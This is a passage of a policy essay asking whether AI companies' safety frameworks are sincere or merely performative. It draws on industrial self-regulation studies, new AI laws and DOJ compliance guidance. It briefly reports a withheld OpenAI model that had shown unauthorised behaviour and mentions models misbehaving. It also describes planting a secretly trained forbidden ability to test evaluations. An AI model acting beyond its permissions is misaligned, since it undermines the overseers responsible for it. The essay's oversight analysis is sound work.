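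Public resignations overrepresent alarmed staff, because employees who think the company is careful enough mostly stay and say nothing, and those who leave for an ordinary job rarely write essays about it. As an invented example, suppose a company where deadlines distort safety decisions has a 90% chance of at least one alarmed public resignation in a year. A company where they don't may still have a 60% chance, because it also employs hundreds of people who worry about AI. After reading about such a resignation, someone who thought the two cases equally likely should raise the probability that deadlines distort the company's safety decisions only from 50% to 60% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)).

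Staff who stay are also biased, since their pay and shares depend on the company. Those who leave may have money at stake too. After Robinson's essay appeared, people online demanded that anyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. Disclosure would help, though it could raise or lower a critic's credibility. Criticism from someone who still owns a lot of shares is more credible, because they could lose money by it.

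Evidence from a wider group of employees reduces these biases but doesn't remove them. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, so the concern extends well beyond the people who have quit. But the letter is weak evidence of whether a manager ever cut short a safety test.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a cycle at Meta, Google and OpenAI in which a company sets up an idealistic team, commercial incentives take over, the team gradually loses funding, and its members speak out. The pattern is plausible, and what happened to Leike's team fits it. But this account has the same limitation, because reporters hear about the cases that end in public complaints, while teams that quietly keep their budgets don't make the news.

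Testimony is better evidence that pressure exists than that it changed a decision. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure over judgements about thresholds but still thought Anthropic had made reasonable ones. Former OpenAI employees allege, more specifically, that GPT-4 went into use in India too early and in violation of internal safety procedures. But that was before the Preparedness Framework existed, and a breach does not by itself show why it happened.

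A dated record of a single launch could provide much stronger evidence. It would include the test plan staff agreed in advance, any request from the safety team for more time or stronger safeguards, and the company's answer. If the company cited a launch date or a rival's product, and nobody had learned anything new about the model's dangers, the record would show an incentive changing a safety decision. Successive drafts of a threshold assessment would show the same thing if the conclusion became milder while the test results stayed the same.

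One launch would not show how often this happens, but Robinson's 12 launches would be a good start. For each, OpenAI could give an outside reviewer the planned and actual days of testing, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the chief executive's decision. Robinson's diagnosis would be hard to dispute if testing shrank mainly when a competitor was about to release something. If the safety team usually got the time it asked for even when a competitor's release was close, his resignation would look more like an honest disagreement about how much care is enough.

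## Whether outside enforcement closes the gap

An outsider could review OpenAI's past launches only with the company's consent or a legal power to demand its records, and governments have begun to create such powers. If frameworks fail mainly because companies enforce their own promises, an outside enforcer should get companies to keep more of those promises. But outside enforcement may mostly improve documentation if the main problem is that nobody knows which safeguards work.

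Studies of other industries can help separate the two, because pollution is much easier to measure than the risk of an AI catastrophe.

### A chemical industry programme without penalties

The American chemical industry started the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public had come to distrust the whole industry. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to keep reducing their waste, for example, but let each company choose its own targets. Each company's chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's directors called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but never did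 so for neglecting the codes.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighting more dangerous chemicals more heavily. They estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and type of production, then compared that estimate with what the plant reported.

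Companies that polluted more than was typical for their line of business were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. A second analysis, which in effect compared companies with themselves before and after they joined or left, found that membership made no significant difference, but it had little data because few companies joined or left in those years. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but they found no evidence that it helped.

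Other possible explanations are that members reported their emissions more fully or had fewer easy improvements left. The codes also covered matters that King and Lenox did not measure, such as preparing for accidents. Still, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so members could truthfully claim great progress. Only a comparison with non-members could show that the programme might have contributed little to it.

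The early AI safety frameworks worked similarly, and the six companies that missed the Seoul deadline faced no penalty. King and Lenox could do their study because federal law required every large plant to report its emissions. AI companies publish no comparable figure for risk, so an AI safety programme that achieved nothing would be much harder to recognise.

By 2002 the chemical industry had tightened its programme by replacing the codes with a new management system and adding a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes use impartial checks and pressure from campaigners or governments.

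### Watching companies and threatening them

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to learn when companies keep their promises to police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely to if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment.

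One plausible explanation for the different effects of inspections and threats is that a manager who volunteers a promise already wants to keep it, and regular inspections help that manager win arguments over money and time. A manager who promises in order to avoid a penalty has already avoided it by promising. But regulators probably threaten the plants they trust least, so the threat itself may not have caused the difference.

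Plants with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation is useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

If the same is true of AI companies, a sincere framework has a reasonable chance of working when somebody monitors the company, and a performative one has very little. Monitoring competitors matters too, because a company that knows its rivals will also be inspected has less reason to fear that caution will only put it behind.

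Customers can do some of the monitoring. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China that held certificates for international management standards. How well these firms complied depended partly on how closely their customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from them. Business customers of AI companies will probably check whether a model leaks their data. They have much less reason to check whether it could help a stranger make a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

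### Changing who pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution and report to the regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, so an honest auditor risked losing the next contract. Many audits sold for less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors did not take them all.

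Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 plants. They randomly selected half of the plants in each of two regions for a new system:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
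- Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

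Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the false reports were not just the work of a few unusually dishonest firms. This is an unusually direct test of whether incentives change how people carry out a written rule.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for plants far above the limit, so those plants were most at risk from an honest report.

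Random assignment makes this much firmer evidence than either of the American studies. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not separate the effects, although they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The experiment also depended on a regulator willing to punish and on a kind of harm that a second team could measure soon afterwards.

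### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear companies have made self-regulation work better than the chemical industry did. After the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, a panel appointed by President Carter recommended an industry body to raise standards. This led to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO evaluates each plant and shares the results with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of their peers.

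INPO's members elect its board, which at one time consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of power companies, according to the website of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Even so, the political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss, judged that INPO greatly reduced the risk of accidents. He gave three reasons that did not apply to the chemical industry: the nuclear industry was small, regulation limited competition between its companies, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

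The NRC still sorts reactors into five categories and requires any in the worst to shut down. In 2026, it rated none in the worst three. We can't tell from that record how much INPO contributed. The industry's own trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, jointly credits plant operators' safety culture, the NRC, INPO and a change in regulatory approach in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling, but its co-chairman wanted such a body in addition to strong federal regulation.

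Like nuclear power companies, leading AI companies are few, and a disaster at one would damage the reputation of all. But AI companies compete fiercely with each other. Power companies can share lessons from a near miss without losing many customers, whereas Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence to avoid helping rivals. The United States also has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, since none of the state laws on frameworks lets a regulator shut down a model for inadequate safeguards.

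### What AI law now checks

California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. New York's governor signed amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In Illinois, SB 315 requires large developers to register from January 2027 and to have a framework and an annual audit from January 2028.

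The New York and Illinois laws define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million that trains models using more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with less computing power falls outside the definition however dangerous it is. Both laws require a framework to cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and the protection of model weights, but let each company decide how strict to be.

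The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and regulators have been able to fine their developers since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must send their safety framework to the EU's AI Office and report on each of their riskiest models. They must also let outside evaluators test these models, unless they cannot find qualified evaluators or the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe.

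| Law | Does a framework exist? | Does the company follow it? | Does it work? | Who pays for outside checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Required | Fines for breaches, but no required audit | Not checked | No audit required |
| New York RAISE Act | Required | Fines for breaches, but no required audit | Not checked | No audit required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Required from 2028 | Annual audit, and fines for breaches | Mostly not checked | The company |
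| EU AI Act and code of practice | Required of signatories | The AI Office can demand documents and impose fines | Partly checked, since the AI Office can test models itself | The company, for evaluations under the code |

The AI Office can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model, which brings it closest to the NRC. The state laws mostly rely on an attorney general to sue. New York requires an office in its financial regulator to review incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. This begins the kind of surveillance that seemed to help in Short and Toffel's study, but reading a company's summaries is much weaker than inspecting the company.

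Illinois goes furthest of the three states in checking compliance. Its bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, with support from AI companies, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives an auditor access to unredacted documents and requires the auditor to report any material departure from the law, including any failure to follow the framework. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough power. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

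In Illinois, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but auditors in Gujarat filed false reports even without fees that depended on the result, because they wanted the plants to hire them again. Gujarat limited how long an auditor could serve the same company even before the experiment, but Illinois does not. Illinois also does not require anyone to repeat any of the auditor's checks.

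Illinois could fix much of this with existing methods. Its law already requires large developers to pay a share of the cost of administering it. The state could collect the auditors' fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. It could also have a second team rerun a random sample of a company's tests for dangerous abilities. The main obstacle is that few people have the necessary skills, and many of them work for the companies or may want to.

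Even an honest audit would leave the means-ends gap mostly open. The auditors in Gujarat measured pollution, the harm itself, but those in Illinois will mainly check whether a company followed its own document, so a company could pass by keeping modest promises. A clean audit might then impress judges, as grievance procedures did in Edelman's research. By contrast, the auditors who certify American submarines hold shipyards to requirements the Navy sets.

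The audit under the Illinois law could go beyond procedure, because it covers the whole section on frameworks, which also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who took that ban seriously would have to ask whether the company had good grounds for calling a model safe, as well as whether it had run the promised tests. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and an auditor who wants to be hired again will probably concentrate on procedure.

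### What the laws do for employees who speak up

Regulators with few inspectors depend on employees to report problems. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California protects certain employees and lets them sue over retaliation, the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes.

Illinois will require large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. The channel is broader than Anthropic's existing one because employees can use it to report a specific and substantial danger to the public as well as a breach of the law.

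The new Illinois whistleblower protections apply only to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to find a problem may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. They also cover only reports to state or federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, which excludes reports to outside evaluators such as METR. Two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 said the dispute was about what they had told METR or other outside organisations. The Illinois protections would not clearly have helped them, even if they had been in force.

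### Whether liability makes companies promise less

If regulators can punish a company for breaking a published promise, its lawyers may advise it to make fewer promises, since detailed ones give an investigator more claims to check for deception. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios later reported that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

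The state laws add to this problem. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company can defend a false statement about risk by showing that it was reasonable and made in good faith. Neither the act nor the Illinois law has such an exception for a company that fails to follow its own framework. Publishing an optimistic assessment is therefore legally safer than adopting a strict rule and breaking it by accident. Anthropic moved in the legally safer direction when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026.

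There is little evidence that the law caused that change. The change came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but Karnofsky had begun pushing for it a year earlier, before California passed the law. Google DeepMind and xAI also weakened some of their promises in 2025, before any of the three state laws took effect, so companies have other reasons to promise less.

Meta is a better example of the effect. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the AI Act. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed, so the prospect of enforcement did not deter most of the leading companies.

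Liability can also make companies more candid, and may have led Anthropic to acknowledge in its prospectus that it had met its AI research threshold. It can do the same for auditors. Johnston, in a Harvard working paper on companies' environmental claims, points out that all companies have an incentive to hide bad news and exaggerate good news. Private certification solves this only if the certificates are credible, which raises the question of who should be liable for misleading ones.

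The state fines are probably too small to have much effect in either direction. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, which at that quarter's rate would be about $2 billion for Anthropic. If fines make companies promise less, the effect should appear first in the frameworks they send to the AI Office.

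A legal minimum would limit how little companies could promise. Currently, New York and Illinois let a company change its framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later, so a company about to break one of its own rules can delete it first. Lawmakers could require public notice before a weaker rule takes effect. They could also set a few requirements that no company may drop, such as conditions for halting development, so that a company with a strict framework would not face more legal risk than a rival that had promised very little.

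## How to tell an ineffective framework from a performative one

How much outside pressure a company needs depends partly on why it breaks its promises. It may mean to keep its framework but reward the wrong behaviour, or it may never have intended to make sacrifices. Both kinds of company will miss commitments, so a missed commitment is weak evidence of motive.

OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently got far less than the fifth of computing power that the company had pledged. OpenAI's leaders may have meant the pledge but turned down one request after another because a product always seemed to need the chips more urgently, or they may have liked the announcement and never planned to supply the chips. The team would have run short either way. A performative company can also have a means-ends gap as easily as a policy-practice gap, by faithfully running tests that it knows are useless.

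A company's wish for public trust is also a poor guide to its motives. A company that works hard on safety will want credit for it, and Wang and colleagues note that earning public trust was one of the three duties companies accepted in the White House commitments.

### What makes an act informative

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when an action reveals something that words can't. He considered employers who can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant is. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the others are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive group 1, in money, time and effort, and the more productive group half as much.

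Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* raises an applicant's pay by 1. The less productive applicants would have to spend y* to reach it, so they don't if y* is more than 1. The more productive ones would spend y*/2, so they do as long as y* is less than 2. When y* is between 1 and 2, education separates the two groups perfectly, even though it makes nobody more productive. Below 1 everyone gets the education and above 2 nobody does, so the employer can't tell the groups apart.

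A company's decision to delay a model can work in a similar way. Suppose, using invented figures, that a delay would earn the company public trust worth $40 million. A sincere company also values the extra safety at $60 million, while a performative one doesn't value it at all. If the delay costs $20 million, both companies will accept it for the trust alone. If it costs $70 million, only the sincere company will. If it costs $150 million, neither will, so refusing a ruinous pause does not show that a company is performative.

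If nobody outside the company can see the delay, it earns no trust. The performative company then won't accept even the $20 million delay, but the sincere company still will. A small private sacrifice can therefore be better evidence of sincerity than a larger public one.

An expensive act helps distinguish a sincere company from a performative one only if it is more attractive to the sincere company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra to add stricter safeguards. But after the Hugging Face break-in, a company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same.

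Spence's model also leaves out reputation, because it describes people who look for work only occasionally and have little reason to become known for honest signals. A leading AI company makes new promises with almost every model, so a company with a performative framework might keep an expensive promise today to make governments believe its next ten. If that raised the value of a visible delay from $40 million to $80 million, the company would accept a delay costing $70 million, and the delay would no longer distinguish it from a sincere company.

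In 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea of costly signals to AI and distinguished four kinds. The first ties the sender's hands, as a public commitment does by making it embarrassing to back down later. The second has sunk costs, such as the price of building a testing facility, and the third has costs that arrive in instalments, such as those of continuous verification. The fourth has early costs that the sender can partly recover, such as those of research into models that are easier to interpret.

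Pause commitments are meant to bind a company's future choices, but Anthropic was able to release itself from its own. Measures that require continued spending are more useful for judging whether a company is still sincere, because its leaders have to keep choosing to fund them. OpenAI's continuous monitoring of its models is one example. Spending that a company can recover is weaker evidence, since research that makes a model easier to understand may also make it a better product.

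### What companies do and write in private

The most informative act would be a sacrifice that the company never expected outsiders to discover. Two cases come close. Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022, before ChatGPT made such products famous, which probably lost it investment and publicity. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

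The OpenAI case shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the Wall Street Journal first reported the delay, and OpenAI announced it a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. OpenAI may have made the decision without considering publicity, or it may have wanted good news to discuss at the White House. It would help to know when OpenAI made the decision and whether anyone had already drafted an announcement. A model that acts without permission is also a worse product, so a company concerned only with profit might have held it back too.

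A company can also choose which of its private sacrifices for safety to reveal, so an outside reviewer should look at every launch in a given period, including those where the safety team asked for a delay and didn't get one.

Internal records can show whether people gave the same reasons in private as in public. An executive's message asking staff not to find that a model has crossed a threshold until after a funding round would be strong evidence against sincerity. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. Anthropic was less candid about the pace of its research in its public August report than in the private version, but companies have legitimate reasons to withhold technical details. Records that match public statements can also mislead, because employees who expect lawyers to read their messages write carefully, and some of the most important conversations happen in person.

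### What a company prepares before it has to

A company that expects to keep a promise will usually start preparing early. If it has promised to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers, it needs to hire security engineers long before a model reaches the relevant threshold. It also has to decide who can block a release before any particular release is in dispute. Leaders who grant a veto that early take a risk, whereas almost any company will spend money on security just after a break-in.

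A company's total safety spending can be misleading, because it may include ordinary customer support or reliability work, and a sincere young company may spend little because it is short of money. A company can also give a veto to someone who will never use it. It is more useful to know what the safety staff asked for, what they got, and what the product teams got in the same months. Anthropic's original promise to keep enough money for a pause was good evidence of this kind, so its removal matters.

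The quality of a company's tests also helps distinguish the two, because a performative company has good reason to choose tests that its models will pass. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability, and the company can use either of two tests, neither of which ever raises a false alarm. One test detects the ability 90% of the time when it is present, so a pass lowers the chance that the model has it from 50% to about 9% (0.1 ÷ 1.1). The other detects it only 10% of the time, so a pass lowers the chance only to about 47% (0.9 ÷ 1.9). After a pass on either test, the company could truthfully announce that its test had found nothing.

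Reviewers can check whether a safety test catches problems by planting one, for example by giving testers a model that its developers have secretly trained to have a forbidden ability. They can also ask the company to write down, before testing, which results would make it hold the model back. If no result would, the test has no influence on the release.

But many sincere companies run weak tests because nobody has invented better ones, and a frightening result can also advertise how powerful a model is. A commenter on *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, a post on the LessWrong forum, wrote "Can't report what you don't find," arguing that punishing a company for the abilities it reports encourages all companies to test less. If regulators do this, they could make sincere companies behave like performative ones.

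Until leaders learn that the company's rewards undermine its rules, the conflict may be an honest oversight. The longer they leave it alone after a clear warning, as Wells Fargo's leaders did with its sales targets, the harder it is to believe that they want the rules to work.

Even then, competition for staff may make it hard to cut rewards for speed, as Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts. A company can also change its official bonus formula while still promoting the people who ship fastest. The later careers of people who delayed a launch are therefore better evidence than the formula.

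### Revisions and breaches

Sincere and performative companies both revise their frameworks, but a sincere company should sometimes make its rules stricter when it could have left them alone. When it loosens them, it should do so well before they apply and give reasons that outsiders can check. Anthropic's May 2025 revision does badly on direction and timing, because it loosened the company's security standard by excluding some insiders eight days before the standard first applied.

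The company's larger revision of February 2026 also loosened its policy, but came with a long explanation. Mowshowitz, who strongly criticised the change, notes that Anthropic began by reviewing its original hopes for the policy and reported mixed results. A performative company would have less reason to publish its disappointments. But a company with good writers can supply an explanation for almost any change, so it helps to ask whether the stated reason also led to changes that were inconvenient for the company. For instance, if a company says it loosened a rule because the science was too uncertain, it should also have become more cautious about other claims that rest on the same science.

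Even a late revision can be honest, and a framework that never changes is not necessarily healthy, since nobody may be using it.

A sincere company that discovers it has broken its own rules should trace the breach to its causes and change them, even if they include a senior manager's deadlines. Only punishing individuals, as Wells Fargo did, is not enough. The company should also protect whoever reported the problem.

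Admitting a breach is weaker evidence of sincerity in the United States than it once seemed, because it can now be in a company's legal interest. Under a policy that the Justice Department announced in March 2026, companies that report their own misconduct may avoid criminal charges or pay much smaller penalties, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The department also expects them to analyse the root causes and discipline those responsible, as Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains, so a well-advised company knows in advance what a good response looks like. Admitting to breaking a voluntary safety framework brings fewer legal benefits, since doing so is usually not a crime. The most informative part of the response is whether the company is still paying for the fixes a year later,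 after public attention has faded.

### How prosecutors judge a company's good faith

American prosecutors face the same problem when a company breaks the law despite having a policy against it. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives them three main questions: whether the company designed its programme well, whether it applies the programme in good faith, and whether the programme works in practice. The department wants them to identify any "paper program", which is close to a performative framework.

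The department restates the question of good faith as whether the programme has enough resources and power to work, so prosecutors don't have to guess what executives believed. Many of its more detailed questions match the tests above.

| Evidence of sincerity | A related question for prosecutors |
|---|---|
| Costly acts that outsiders could not see | Did the company stop or change any deals because compliance staff raised concerns? |
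| Private records that match public statements | Do the records allow a reliable account of decisions and warnings? |
| Money, staff and veto power before a deadline | Did the company refuse requests for resources, and on what grounds? |
| Tests that can return bad news | Does the company check that its reporting hotline works, and does it discourage reports? |
| Rewards changed after a known conflict | Can staff meet their commercial targets while following the rules? |
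| Well-timed and well-explained revisions | Do changes to the programme reflect lessons from earlier problems? |
| A serious response to a breach | Did the company honestly analyse the root causes? |

The Justice Department expanded its questions about pay in March 2023, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Revises Its Guidance on Corporate Compliance Programs*. Prosecutors ask whether compliance staff help design and award executives' bonuses, and whether the company can cancel or take back a bonus if misconduct is discovered. They also ask how often it has done so and how much money was involved, and they compare the pay, rank and turnover of compliance staff with those of other important departments.

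Wells Fargo's sales plans would have looked bad to a reviewer who asked whether staff could meet their targets without breaking the rules. At an AI company, a reviewer could ask whether a team can meet its launch date if every required test takes as long as planned. If it can't, the company has effectively decided that someone will cut a test short.

The department also warns prosecutors that misconduct alone does not prove a programme was ineffective, and that a programme that caught the misconduct early may have been working well. By the same reasoning, OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit when they are quick to find misbehaviour in their own models.

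On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance for companies that develop or use advanced AI. According to Rob Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, the main addition is that prosecutors are to judge whether a company can reconstruct what people instructed an AI system to do, what warnings they received and what the system did. Prosecutors should also ask whether it was reasonable for the company to use an AI provider that does not store prompts and answers. A company that keeps no record of its decisions removes much of the evidence for and against its sincerity.

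The DOJ's new guidance on corporate use of AI separates competence from motive. Prosecutors may find a company's controls inadequate without concluding that anyone had a guilty mind, which most crimes require. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that prosecutors may also give a company credit for a serious programme that failed to prevent misconduct. But telling an AI system to "follow the law" does not by itself show that a company's controls work.

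These criteria have limits as a model for judging safety frameworks. The department calls them neither a checklist nor a formula, so two prosecutors could look at the same company and disagree. Companies can also read the questions and prepare good answers. Prosecutors partly overcome this by demanding documents and questioning employees under oath, which outside critics of AI companies cannot do.

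### Combining the evidence

No single test settles the matter, but an observer can combine them with Bayes' theorem, which gives the right way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose the observer thinks a company equally likely to be sincere or performative. The company then misses a promise. The observer thinks this had a 70% chance of happening if the company is sincere and an 80% chance if it is performative. The probability that the company is sincere becomes:

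(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.35 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 47%

The observer has barely changed their mind. They later learn that the company delayed a model at great expense without expecting anyone outside to find out. Then the company loosens a rule, without explanation, just before the rule would have applied. The table shows how each discovery in turn changes the views of observers who start with different opinions. All the probabilities are illustrative.

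| Evidence | Chance if sincere | Chance if performative | Sceptic's view | Even odds | Optimist's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Missed promise | 0.7 | 0.8 | 18% | 47% | 78% |
| Costly, unobserved delay | 0.3 | 0.05 | 57% | 84% | 95% |
| Unexplained loosening just before a rule applies | 0.15 | 0.45 | 30% | 64% | 88% |

The ratio between the two chances determines how much a piece of evidence matters. It is six to one for the hidden delay and close to one to one for the missed promise. The sceptic and the optimist accept the same facts and ratios, yet they end up at 30% and 88% because they started so far apart. Much of the public argument about AI companies may be like this, with people arguing over the latest incident when they disagree about the companies' earlier conduct.

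If outsiders could see the delay, a performative company might have had a 20% chance of making it to win trust. The ratio would then be only 1.5 to one, and the observer who began with even odds would move from 47% to 57% on learning of the delay, instead of to 84%. Finding no delay is even weaker evidence, lowering the figure only from 47% to 39%, because most sincere companies in the example would not have delayed either.

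The calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the company is sincere, but often they aren't. A sincere company that has just been through an expensive delay might well decide that the rule that caused it was badly written. If that doubled its chance of loosening the rule from 0.15 to 0.3, the final figure would be 78% instead of 64%. An observer may also count the same fact twice, for example when a company fails to keep a promise because it loosened the rule.

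This method also assumes that every company is either sincere or performative throughout, although its leaders may disagree or change their minds. Two people can best use the numbers to find where they disagree, by each writing down how likely they think a given act would be under either explanation.

### Why the diagnosis affects the remedy

If a framework is sincere but ineffective, the company's leaders have a reason to help fix it. They may need to reward launches less, pay for better tests, or give a reviewer the power to say no. Outside experts who find weaknesses are helping them. Industry-wide rules can also help, because they protect a careful company from rivals that would exploit its caution.

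The same advice is nearly useless to a performative company, because its leaders control the changes. They can create a safety bonus that is easy to earn, or give the veto to someone who will never use it, and the framework will look more convincing. Such a company needs outside compulsion, such as auditors it doesn't choose, fines large enough to matter, and a regulator that can stop a release. This fits Short and Toffel's finding that companies with poor compliance records were less likely to keep their promises.

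The Justice Department already makes this kind of connection. Prosecutors consider the quality of a company's compliance programme when deciding on charges, fines and whether to impose a monitor, an outsider who checks that the company keeps its word. A company that has improved and tested its controls is more likely to avoid a monitor. The March 2026 policy weakens this link by exempting any company that reports its own misconduct and cooperates fully from having a monitor, since a company could do both out of self-interest and still need one.

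If a regulator treats a sincere company as performative, the staff may hide bad news and the lawyers will make the framework vaguer. If it treats a performative company as sincere, the public relies on protections that don't exist. If the second mistake is ten times as harmful as the first, compulsion is the better choice unless the chance that the company is sincere is above 10/11, or about 91%. In the table, only the optimist's estimate ever passes that level, and the loosened rule brings it back below. A government can therefore reasonably insist on outside checks for the worst dangers, even for a company it believes is probably sincere.

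This partly supports the objection that motives don't matter at all. The victims of a catastrophe would gain nothing from learning that the company had meant well, and courts and regulators often do better to look at results. Gujarat's regulator didn't need to know what factory owners intended once it had accurate measurements of their pollution.

With AI, the most important results may come too late to act on, and years without a catastrophe prove little. A company's intentions help people predict how it will handle future models under unfamiliar pressures. They also affect which reforms are likely to work. But basic protections shouldn't depend on intentions, because intentions are hard to verify and leaders change often. Every company should meet a minimum standard, and judgements about its sincerity can help decide how closely to watch it and how much discretion to leave it.

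### Leaders who deceive themselves

Some leaders fit neither description well. They sincerely believe they would stop if a model were dangerous, but whenever the question comes up, they find a reason why this model is different. They would say the same thing in private as in public, so their emails would contain no evidence of deceit.

The criminal law concept of wilful blindness covers part of this. It means suspecting the truth and deliberately avoiding confirming it. Rob Robinson explains that, under the December 2026 guidance, it can support a criminal charge where the offence allows for it. An executive who cancels a test for fear of the result is wilfully blind in the ordinary sense, whether or not they broke any law, while one who sincerely thinks the test is unnecessary is merely wrong. The two can look the same from outside, and an executive who has cancelled enough tests may not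 be sure of their own reasons.

Leaders' preparations for a pause are better evidence of their sincerity than their statements are. Leaders who expect to pause one day will set money aside, choose a reviewer who sometimes disagrees with them, and let tests run to the end. Those who only imagine pausing tend to put these things off.

A company could also make self-deception harder by having its leaders write down, well before a launch, what evidence would make them delay it and how long a delay they would accept. An outsider would keep the document and compare it with what the leaders did. Karnofsky's private description of when Anthropic should pause alone could serve this purpose if someone outside the company held a copy. Departing from the document once might be sensible, since nobody can foresee everything. After three or four departures, the leaders would have good reason to doubt their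 own judgement, and outsiders to stop relying on it. The remedy should then be much the same as for a performative framework, because internal reforms work only if the people in charge want to hear bad news.
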